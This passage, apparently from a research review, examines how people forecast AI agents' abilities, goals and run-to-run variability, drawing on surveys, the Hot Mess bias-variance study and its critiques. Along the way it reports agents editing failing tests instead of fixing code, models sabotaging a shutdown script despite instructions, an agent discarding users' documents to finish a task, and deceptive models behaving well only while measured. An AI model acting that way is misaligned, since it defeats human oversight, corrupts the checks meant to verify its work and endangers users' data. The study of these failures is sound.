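In contrast to the research on reason and feeling, one survey suggests that people who know AI well expect more intelligent systems to be less consistent in pursuing goals. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) first published the survey on a blog, and *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) also reports it, though that paper mainly measures how much models' errors vary between runs. The participants were 14 neuroscience and machine-learning researchers whom Sohl-Dickstein knew personally. Four of them listed 60 entities in total: machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five participants then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence.

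The more intelligent the first group considered an entity, the less coherent the second group tended to rank it. Hägele and colleagues show that this held separately for living creatures, AI models and human organizations. Sohl-Dickstein also found that participants ranked machine-learning models as far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. No participant ranked both qualities or knew the hypothesis, so the pattern can't come from participants deliberately trading one quality off against the other.

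The meaning of the coherence rankings is less clear. The instructions asked how well a single fixed goal could explain the entity's behavior, how well that behavior fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior". *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* objects that this wording conflates at least two ideas. For example, a person with many compatible interests may never undermine any of them, even though no single goal explains everything that person does. The six participants ranked the entities quite differently, perhaps because they interpreted the instructions differently. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* adds that the sample was too small and the judgments of coherence were probably inaccurate. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot.

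Sohl-Dickstein also suggests that people may just find it harder to understand the goals of more intelligent entities. A crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone, but it does many more things that people can't explain. Dennett's lectern, which "wants" to stay where it is, would be perfectly coherent by this standard because it does only one thing. So the survey may have measured how easily participants could think of a goal for each entity rather than how consistently they thought it pursued one.

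The survey doesn't necessarily contradict the belief that AI is driven by reason. The researchers surveyed were asked about goals and compared AI models with one another and with other entities, while participants in Vijayakumar and colleagues' first study were asked about reason and feeling and rated either AI or a typical person. Someone could consistently believe both that a language model handles each request without emotion and that no single goal connects its answers. That person might predict that the coding agent with a failing test would fix the code on one run and edit the test on the next, whereas someone who expected a rational planner would predict the same choice whenever the circumstances were the same. Neither group was asked to make such a prediction.

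## How people extrapolate from an AI's successes and failures

To predict what a coding agent will do about a failing test, a supervisor needs to consider its abilities as well as its goals, because an agent that aims to repair a program may be unable to. Other people's abilities are fairly easy to judge, because someone who can solve equations can nearly always add. People often reason about AI in the same way, using human ability to judge what should be easy for it. Mueller (2020), in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, uses the term "cognitive anthropomorphism" for the expectation that AI has the same nature as human intelligence, and infers that people have this expectation from how strange the behavior of image-recognition programs often seems to their users.

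The studies that measure how people extrapolate from an AI's successes and failures used chatbots, a diagram-drawing tool and language models answering separate questions. Participants were never asked to forecast how an agent would handle a long task.

### The human generalization function

Nobody can try a language model on every question, so people try it on a few and generalize. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this belief the human generalization function. They write it as *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*), the probability a person assigns to model *f* answering question *x* correctly after seeing its answer to question *x*′. The function covers only whether the answer will be right, not exactly what the model will say.

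An online survey measured how people extrapolate from a language model's successes and failures. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, covering subjects such as law and mathematics as well as logic puzzles. The full data set has 18,972 examples.

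For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates at all. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used more of those. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that hadn't, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule based only on whether the first answer was right. People's generalizations are evidently regular enough for a program to learn. BERT also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). In one example, a wrong answer to a basic question about color made people likely to revise their belief about a difficult chemistry question, while a right answer made little difference.

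### A better model that does worse in use

Vafa and colleagues use an invented example to show how these beliefs can make a better model less useful. Two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with all of mathematics, including single-variable calculus, while a user of the first model soon learns to use it only for arithmetic.

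Suppose there are ten questions of each kind. The first model answers its ten arithmetic questions correctly, so it is right 100% of the time. The second answers all thirty and gets twenty right, or 67%. It gives ten more right answers than the first model, but also ten wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the two models are equally useful. If a wrong answer does more harm than that, the user is better off with the weaker model. The example also assumes that the user doesn't check the answers, since a few wrong ones in single-variable calculus would reveal the gap.

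It is less clear that this happened with real models. Vafa and colleagues tested eight older models, from the small Alpaca to GPT-4. They used BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs and scored each model by how well those predictions matched its performance. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569 out of 1. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, which suits a user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure it will answer correctly, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and Alpaca came first with 0.392.

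Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence, but the gap in scores behind this conclusion is tiny and comes from a sample of 500 pairs of questions. At the setting that produced the gap, the score is almost entirely the average doubt people would have had about a model's wrong answers. The scores therefore imply that people would have been a little over 60% confident in either model's wrong answers. The score also barely reflects how many answers a model gets wrong, although making fewer mistakes is the main advantage of a better model. GPT-4's mistakes may have been slightly harder to foresee, but its users could still have encountered fewer of them.

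Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, solved a puzzle about who was playing where after some soccer players swapped positions, then failed a nearly identical one. People who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would solve the second puzzle, as they would have been right to do with a human.

### Easy mistakes and hard successes

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose an explanation for such beliefs. In their model, people think of ability as a single quantity, so an abler agent does better on every task and every agent does worse on harder ones. People then assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI, which Dreyfuss and Raux call human projection:

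*perceived difficulty for AI* = λ × *difficulty for humans* + (1 − λ) × *actual difficulty for AI*

When λ = 1, people judge how hard a task is for the AI entirely by how hard it is for humans, and when λ = 0, they judge this correctly.

Failing an easy task is stronger evidence that an agent is weak than failing a hard one. Suppose an able agent gets 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak agent gets 70% and 20%. An observer who thinks an agent is equally likely to be either kind sees it fail one question. If the question was hard, the probability that the agent is able falls from 50% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 33%. If it was easy, the probability falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.3) = 14%. Success is stronger evidence of ability when the question is hard, raising the probability to 75%, compared with 58% for an easy one. This reasoning is sound as long as "easy" means easy for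 the agent in question.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the model with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, and its success was almost unrelated to how difficult the problems were for humans. Then 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and 222 others did the same for a randomly chosen person. Participants earned a bonus for accurate estimates.

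People estimated that ChatGPT would solve about 90% of the easiest math problems and about 65% of the hardest, which was too high for the easy problems and too low for the hard ones. Difficulty affected these estimates about half as much as it affected estimates for a person. This difference may partly reflect a belief that machines are good at math, rather than a weaker tendency to project human difficulty onto ChatGPT. As problems got harder, the people who were most optimistic about humans lowered their estimates at nearly the same rate as those judging ChatGPT.

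In the next part, about 800 people judging ChatGPT and 231 judging a person saw a single success or failure on a problem that most people find either very easy or very hard. They then revised their estimate for a different, hard problem. As the model predicts, failing an easy problem lowered estimates more than failing a hard one, but the effect was modest. The fitted slopes imply a difference of about 5 percentage points for ChatGPT and about 11 for a person. Difficulty mattered more when ChatGPT succeeded, as solving a hard problem raised estimates by about 13 points more than solving an easy one.

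These people saw only one result, but in another experiment 117 participants each assigned 60 problems to either a human or an AI and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. Some participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them, while others saw it presented as a "black box". In the final decision, 34% of the Morgan group gave the AI both kinds of problem and 55% chose the best policy, compared with 15% and 73% of the black-box group.

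Dreyfuss and Raux interpret this as evidence that a human-like presentation makes people project more. But their theory also implies that someone who projects fully will never settle on dividing the work, because they expect an AI that is better at one kind of problem to be better at the other. Most participants did divide it, even with Morgan, so experience seems to correct a good deal of the projection. They may also have needed the labels that marked problems as grade-school or high-school level. Dreyfuss and Raux added these after an earlier sample of 309 people, in which the black box didn't increase the share making the best choice.

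### A parenting chatbot and its strange mistakes

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey matches each question to answers that humans have checked, so its advice is sound but sometimes answers the wrong question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a human could more easily make the first mistake.

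In the experiment, 905 parents and people hoping to become parents read the same three useful exchanges with Dewey, followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were understandable mistakes for 451 people and strange ones for 454. Other parents had rated the two kinds as equally unhelpful. The strange mistakes reduced people's estimate of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. At the end, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen understandable ones.

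In the following three weeks, 1.3% and 3.3% of the two groups used the chatbot, or about 6 and 15 people. These numbers are so small that the choice of link is much better evidence than later use. The experiment also shows a different kind of projection, based on which answers seem similar rather than which questions seem hard. Another reason it may be unwise to lose trust over a strange mistake is that the mistake is immediately obvious to the user, as when a parent asks about car seats and reads about baby food.

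### A test that found less projection

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found little sign that errors on easy tasks reduced what people would pay to use an AI tool more than errors on hard tasks did, although they had expected easy errors to put people off more. Their 577 US participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, with the failures always on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents each time it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 after errors on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.161).

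This result limits how much projection could affect what people do, but it doesn't rule out an effect. Two additional errors lowered bids by only two or three cents, and the experiment wasn't precise enough to exclude an effect of that size for easy errors. The average bid also covers new diagrams of every complexity, so it might not have changed if people who learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams bid less for those and more for complex ones. On a questionnaire about how useful people expected AI to be, easy errors lowered scores more than other errors did (p = 0.036).

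Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a pattern of errors unlike a human's if it is easy to learn. People find a calculator predictable even though it is far better than any person at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation. In this experiment, the errors followed complexity exactly, but a coding agent's errors seldom follow such a simple rule.

### When human difficulty is a good guide

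Judging an AI by human standards of difficulty is sound to the extent that it finds the same things hard. Dreyfuss and Raux accept that this may be a sensible starting point for someone who knows little about a system. Their own results came from a model that is now more than three years old, and more recent studies find that people and models share a good deal of difficulty:

- *HUME* (2025) compared people with language models on 19 combinations of a text task and a language. The rank correlation between human and model performance was 0.52 on average and 0.47 for GPT-5, where 1 would mean that the tasks came in exactly the same order.
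- *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave everyday problems about cause and effect to 142 people and 46 models, and found that they made similar errors.
- *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time a human expert needs for a task predicts whether an agent will succeed, though imperfectly.

The exceptions are mostly tasks that people find easy. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, on 108 long tasks such as filing an expense claim. Of the tasks that would take a skilled person more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for the agents. Of those that would take less than half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for the agents and 44.4% were hard. These last two figures are rough because they appear to rest on only nine tasks. In one booking task, an advertisement kept drifting across the screen. A person closes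 it without thinking, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the button used to be.

*Artificial Effort* (2026) found that 23 language models did addition reliably but had trouble counting the zeros in a large grid, which takes people less thought than addition. In *CogToM* (2026), a test of reasoning about other people's minds, models mostly did well on questions where human experts agreed with one another, but they averaged below 30% on a few kinds of question where the experts agreed completely.

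*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that human intuitions about how AI generalizes from task to task are "dramatically off the mark". The correlations support the milder conclusion that difficulty for humans helps predict which tasks current systems will fail, but is much less useful for predicting which they will certainly manage. An AI's failure at something easy may reveal a specific weakness, such as slow reactions or poor counting, but little about its general ability. A supervisor who sees an agent miss a moving button has reason to doubt that it can handle other moving screens, but not that it can fix a difficult bug.

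*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates each question on several demands, such as knowledge of natural science, instead of giving it a single difficulty score. For each demand, researchers plot how often a model succeeds at each level from 0 to 5. They define the model's ability on that demand as the level at which it succeeds half the time when the question's other demands are lower. Someone who knew a coding agent's ability levels could forecast its success on a new task without asking how hard a person would find it.

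### Mistakes about ability and mistakes about goals

A forecast can fail because the observer misjudged what an agent could do or what it was trying to do. For example, a supervisor might expect an agent to fix a program, but the agent edits the test instead. The supervisor misjudged its ability if the agent doubted that it could fix the program, and misjudged its goal if the agent didn't care whether the program worked.

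People who project their own sense of difficulty onto an agent can misjudge its goal as well as its ability. In another invented example, a supervisor is 80% sure that the agent wants a correct program and gives a 20% chance that it cares only about the test result. The bug looks trivial, so they assume that an agent that wants a correct program would edit the test only 5% of the time, while one that cares only about the result would do so 90% of the time. When they find that the agent has edited the test, the probability that it cares only about the result rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04) = 82%. But if the bug is hard for this agent, so that even one that wants a correct program would edit the test half the time, the probability should rise only to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.40) = 31%.

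However, an agent's inability to do a task doesn't excuse everything it does. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, no agent could pass the contradictory tests honestly, but an agent could have stopped and reported the problem. In *OSWorld 2.0*, one agent clicked where a moving button used to be, which is a failure of ability. Another, faced with an unexpected prompt, repeatedly shut down an office program and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. Seeing the screen more accurately wouldn't have helped, because the agent had put finishing the task ahead of protecting the user's files.

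The supervisor can separate the two explanations by giving the agent the same bug several times, with no tests to edit, and checking each repair personally. If the agent nearly always repairs the program, lack of skill is a poor explanation for the edited test, although the agent may have underestimated its skill. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) makes the same distinction by measuring a system's propensities, or what it tends to do, as well as its capabilities. The distinction also affects the next forecast, because an agent that edits tests only when it can't repair the program should edit them less as it becomes more capable, while one that aims only for a passing test may edit them even when the bug is a one-letter typo.

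## When an agent's behaviour varies from run to run

Giving a coding agent the same bug several times helps to separate its goal from its skill, but the results may vary. Suppose that in ten runs with the same instructions and files, the agent repairs the program seven times and edits the test three times. A rational planner with one goal, fixed beliefs and a single best action would do the same thing every time. A supervisor who saw one run with an edited test, and concluded that the agent only wants a passing test, would be wrong about most later runs. One who saw a repair and expected more repairs would be right more often, but couldn't predict which runs would be exceptions. A supervisor who treats the agent as Boltzmann-rational would instead forecast the probability of each action, and could do no better than get those probabilities right.

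Agents vary partly because the software samples each token at random. One different word early in a run can lead the agent to open a different file, which changes what it reads from then on. Developers can set the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero so that the software always takes the most probable token, but runs can still differ. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding errors in the arithmetic, which can change with the number of other requests a server is handling. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a coding agent attempted 980 web-development tasks twice at a temperature of zero, and on 113 of them (11.5%) it passed once and failed once.

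### Bias and variance

Two agents can fail equally often and still differ greatly in how predictable they are. Imagine that agent X always fails one task in four and always passes the rest, while agent Y passes every task 75% of the time. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, with 1 as the target. The error on a task is the squared distance between the score and the target, averaged over many runs. If *p* is the agent's pass rate on that task, the error is 1 − *p*, and it splits into two parts:

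1 − *p* = (1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first part is the squared bias, which measures how far the agent's average result is from the target. The second is the variance, which measures how much individual runs scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance across all tasks divided by the total error.

| | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
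| Agent X | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent Y | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.75 |

A supervisor who has watched X attempt each task once can predict every later run. With Y, the best policy is to always predict a pass, which is right 75% of the time. Predicting that each run will match the previous one is right only 62.5% of the time. The two agents are also hard to tell apart from a few runs, since Y passes a given task three times in a row 42% of the time.

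If a supervisor states a probability of success before each run and is scored by squared error, the lowest average score they can achieve equals the variance. That is 0 for X and 0.1875 for Y, even if the supervisor knows Y's pass rate exactly. Knowing Y's goal as well wouldn't help unless the supervisor could see in advance something that distinguishes successful runs from failed ones.

### The *Hot Mess* experiments

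Hägele and colleagues used this split to study how AI systems fail. They associated bias with consistently pursuing the wrong goal, and variance with behavior that serves no consistent goal. They mainly tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. Most of the tests were multiple-choice questions about science, general knowledge or the model's own attitudes to safety. Only one part of the study tested agents, which worked at a command line on the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified.

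Each model attempted each question or problem at least 30 times. For the coding agents, Hägele and colleagues recorded which of a problem's tests passed in each run and applied the squared-error formula used for X and Y. For the multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a logarithmic version of the split. For each science or general-knowledge question, they put ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and collected three answers with each set. Some of the variance on those questions therefore comes from changes in the prompt rather than from repeating the same task.

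The clearest result, from Hägele and colleagues, is that error-incoherence rose with how long a model reasoned about a question and, on SWE-bench, with how many actions it took. Questions that prompt longer reasoning are also harder, so they also compared runs on the same question, split at the median length. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

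Model size had a mixed effect. As Qwen3 models got larger, error-incoherence fell on easy general-knowledge questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend for the hardest was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster, which suggests that they learned what to aim for before they could reach it reliably.

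A larger reasoning budget made models more accurate and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Ensembling, which combines several attempts, lowered it much more. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to the same science question, and the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number averaged while the bias stayed the same. If averaging cut agent Y's variance to a quarter, its error-incoherence would drop from 0.75 to 0.43. But an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't average that action with others. A supervisor could run a coding agent on several copies of a project, but would have to pay for every run.

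### Why longer runs vary more

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts that longer reasoning goes with more variable errors but offers a different explanation. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers seem plausible, while a long argument can do so for several. The pattern would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. Comparing long and short runs on the same question doesn't rule this out, because the long runs could still reach more answers.

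The objection weakens any claim that longer reasoning makes a model erratic, as does the modest benefit of larger reasoning budgets. But the correlation is useful for prediction whatever its cause. If a coding agent has taken far more steps than it usually needs on a problem, a supervisor has reason to be less sure how the run will end. The models studied date from 2025, though, and the length at which outcomes become hard to predict has probably changed.

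### Variable behavior with a constant goal

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will probably do so in ways that "do not correspond to pursuit of any stable goal". Variance alone doesn't establish this. Agent Y might try to repair the program in every run and fail to find the bug in a quarter of them. Its error-incoherence would be 0.75 even though its goal never changed. X's consistent failure doesn't show that it has the wrong goal either, since one task in four may be too hard for it. *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* makes a similar point about bias, which can reflect a model's inabilities as well as its inclinations.

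Varying one's behaviour can even be the best way to reach a goal. A commenter on that critique notes that the optimal strategy in many games is random. Someone playing rock-paper-scissors against a skilled opponent should choose unpredictably, so an observer who knows the player wants to win still can't predict the next move. A rational planner may also have two equally good options and no reason to choose the same one every time.

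Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, identify two further causes of variation compatible with stable goals. One is ambiguous instructions. In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a series of problems, even though they had been told to allow it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later found that most of this resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the problems. The other cause is indifference. Models forced to choose which country's citizens to save give varying answers, but when Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

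"Fix the failing test" is ambiguous in this way. If an agent edits the test in three runs out of ten, the supervisor can add that the tests must not change and repeat the runs. If the agent then edits the test much less often, that would suggest it had been interpreting the request differently from run to run. If it edits the test about as often as before, ambiguity would be a poor explanation.

To see how much variation remains without these causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions on which a model should have a settled position, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. They put each question 20 times to 16 chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic, without tools. The models included several from 2026, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5. Another language model then checked each model's answers to a question for contradictions. Depending on the model, all 20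 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions.

Versions of GPT-4.1 given extra training on a narrow set of examples did much worse. One that had been trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times who it was. This is closer to having no stable character that a supervisor could use to predict its behaviour. But Graham and colleagues designed the test to flag only glaring contradictions, and a chat model that gives consistent opinions about drunk driving may still behave differently from run to run when it has to take fifty actions in a row.

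### The target and the size of the error

Variance depends only on what the agent does, but bias also depends on what the experimenter wants. Suppose an agent edits the tests in 25% of its runs on every task. If the experimenter wants it never to edit them, the error is 0.25 and the error-incoherence is 0.75. If the experimenter wants it always to edit them, the same runs give an error of 0.75 and an error-incoherence of 0.25. If the experimenter only checks whether the tests pass, an agent that always edits them so that they pass has an error of zero.

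Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a well-defined target. They distinguish between two kinds of bias, one from training a model toward the wrong objective and the other from the model missing the objective it was trained on. They believe badly specified objectives had little effect in their own tasks. That is reasonable for multiple-choice questions with a correct answer, but a supervisor often can't specify the target so precisely.

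Error-incoherence can also rise when an agent improves. If an agent has the same pass rate on every task, its error-incoherence equals that pass rate. An agent that passes each task 95% of the time therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.95, compared with 0.75 for Y. But its error is only 0.05 and its variance is 0.0475, compared with 0.1875 for Y, so it is far easier to predict. An agent that passes each task 25% of the time is exactly as variable as Y but has an error-incoherence of only 0.25.

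The logarithmic version exaggerates this effect. Graham and colleagues applied the published code to invented answers to a three-option question. A model that was right eight times out of nine scored 1.0, the maximum. One that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125, although it was just as consistent. The squared-error version gives 0.89 and 0.11 for the same answers, so switching to it doesn't remove the problem.

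This matters most for the claims about model size, since larger models are usually more accurate. Graham and colleagues tested three model families on the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions. In two of the three, error-incoherence was higher for the largest model than for the smallest. But four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagreed, fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. The larger models were therefore more repeatable on these questions, even where their error-incoherence was higher.

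This objection is weaker against the finding about length. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longest, which would tend to lower error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rose. Long and short runs on the same questions were nearly equal in accuracy, so accuracy can't explain much of the difference between them.

### How Hägele and colleagues replied

*Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* argues that Hägele and colleagues used "incoherence" in a technical sense in the hot mess paper and its blog post, but drew conclusions that depend on the word's ordinary sense. They accepted part of this criticism. One of them replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would describe the measure more precisely, and they later revised the blog post to say that the measure concerns only the make-up of errors. It doesn't show how often a model fails or whether the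 steps within a single run fit together.

They disagreed about the effect of model size. According to the critique, larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones in most of the experiments, or were less so. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's five authors, replied that two of its three main comparisons showed a robust rise in incoherence with intelligence. Those two, however, are the survey on perceived coherence and the experiment with small models trained to imitate an optimizer. For ordinary language models, the critique's reading is closer to the data, and Hägele and colleagues call the relationship "inconsistent" in their revised blog post.

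The critique also asks why anyone should be reassured by a model whose variance is 0.001 and whose bias is 0.000001. Nearly all of this model's error is variance, but that doesn't show that it has no harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this would still be a much better position, because any unintended goal the model pursued would vary from run to run. That is true if the variance comes from changing goals, but if it comes from unreliable skill, as it might for Y, the goal could be the same every time. Sohl-Dickstein also argued that a deceptive model would show up as bias, since it would reliably produce an outcome nobody wanted. The critic objected that such a model could behave well as long as anyone was measuring it.

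### Measurements of newer agents

Later studies disagree about how repeatable agents' behaviour is. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times each on 165 research-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They measured consistency as the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is again the pass rate. Agent X would score 1 and agent Y 0.25, and an agent that always fails a task scores as high on it as one that always passes. Consistency was low across all the models, and even the newest didn't reliably improve on both sets of tasks.

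Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways of solving a problem. Another possible reason is that weak agents fail many tasks every time, which counts as perfect consistency on this measure. This may also help explain why this result differs from the one Graham and colleagues got with multiple-choice questions.

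OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, was very consistent across repeated runs of 50 computer-use tasks. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), it earned full credit in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on two tasks, and in no runs on six tasks. If only full credit counts as a pass, its error-incoherence is about 0.05, so it behaves much more like X than like Y. A supervisor who had seen one run of each task could have predicted nearly every later result. In a second version of the test with faster input and output, five tasks varied instead of two, which raises error-incoherence to about 0.12.

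By contrast, *AgentLens* (2026) tested a coding agent built on GLM-5.1, which the researchers chose as a mid-range model whose results were likely to vary. Of 32 scenarios, the agent passed 15 in all five runs, failed one in all five, and had mixed results on the other 16. Yet its overall quality score varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of less than one point on a 100-point scale. Someone who knew only the average score could not have known that the agent was inconsistent on half of the scenarios.

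A natural explanation is that outcomes vary most on tasks near the limit of an agent's ability. Most of GPT-6 Astra's 50 tasks may have been either easy or impossible for it. Rabanser and colleagues looked for this pattern across three difficulty levels of the research-assistant tasks and mostly didn't find it. Consistency tended to rise or fall steadily from the easiest level to the hardest. But those levels may not match how hard the tasks are for each agent, so the explanation is still plausible.

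An average success rate alone hides these differences. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) follows the advice of Bjarnason and colleagues to also report the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in every one of several attempts. For four attempts, that share is 75% for X and 32% for Y.

Pass rates can also hide variation in how an agent reaches its result. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) gave tool-using agents 19 tasks, ten times each, and compared their actions. The order of tool use was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87, while details such as search terms and the wording of messages varied more (0.69). Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but in varying order. In both studies, the broad outline of a run was easier to predict than its details. An agent that repaired the program in seven runs and edited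 the test in three could use the same tools in the same order every time and be recorded as passing all ten.

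## When an agent's goal is not the one observers expect

An agent that does the same thing in every run can still surprise its supervisor, because it may be pursuing a goal the supervisor didn't think of, or pursuing the expected goal with mistaken beliefs about its situation. Repeating a task shows what the agent will do on that task but not why, so the supervisor may still mispredict what it will do on a different task.

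### Measuring effort separately from success

A coding agent that leaves a bug unfixed may lack the skill to fix it, or may not have used the skill it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring goal-directedness, the degree to which an agent uses its abilities in pursuit of a goal:

*goal-directedness* = (*actual score* − *random score*) / (*full-ability score* − *random score*)

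The random score is the average an agent would get by choosing its actions at random, and the full-ability score is the average it would get by using all its relevant skill. A result of 1 means the agent used all of that skill, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

Suppose two agents have to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and the available blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high. Picking at random gives an average of 15 cm. Both agents succeed equally, averaging 16.5 cm, but one measures blocks well enough that it could have averaged 17. It gained 1.5 cm over random picking out of a possible 2, so its goal-directedness is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. The other measures badly and could not have averaged more than 16.5, so it scores 1.

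Everitt and colleagues estimated the full-ability score by testing each skill separately. In the tower task, a language model could measure any block any number of times, with some random error each time. In a separate test, it only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers then simulated how tall its towers would be if its errors when choosing blocks were no larger than in the separate test. In other tasks, the model split the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while being interrupted by random actions and Wikipedia passages.

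Most of the eight models tested from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when the task involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but built its towers from the inaccurate figures anyway. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but its towers were still well below what its measuring skill allowed. So a supervisor who has watched an agent test a single function thoroughly shouldn't assume that it will be as careful with every function in a large project.

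A low score doesn't show that the agent lacks a goal, because the formula covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model with that goal too could be planning well and trading accuracy for speed. The models are also old, and all the tasks used blocks, so the scores are a poor guide to how much effort current agents make.

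### Acting on a mistaken picture

An agent can also choose sensibly and still go wrong because it misperceives its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied an agent that moved through a grid of walls to a goal square. It ran on GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. The agent could see the whole map as text, so an observer following Dennett's recipe would assume it knew where everything was.

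To check, Arghal and colleagues trained small programs, called probes, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions identified about 70% of the squares correctly. They usually put the agent and the goal close to their true positions but missed many of the walls. The researchers found that, on average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true map would have been right on the reconstructed one.

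Many apparent lapses may therefore have been reasonable moves by an agent with an inaccurate map of the grid. But this evidence is weaker than the figure suggests, because with only four possible moves, some wrong ones will fit an inaccurate map by chance. Across all moves, the agent's choices also fitted the true map better (about 87% were optimal) than the reconstructed one (82.5%). Altering the network's internal activity one layer at a time didn't change what the agent did, so it is unclear whether the agent relies on the map that the probes recovered.

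The agent was also drawn to objects irrelevant to its task. When the grid contained a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, although it still reached the goal in nearly all of them. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent collected that key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from games to associate keys with progress. An observer who saw the agent pick up the key in the first grid might well conclude that it needed the key, and would then mispredict most later runs in that grid.

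### Choosing what to work on

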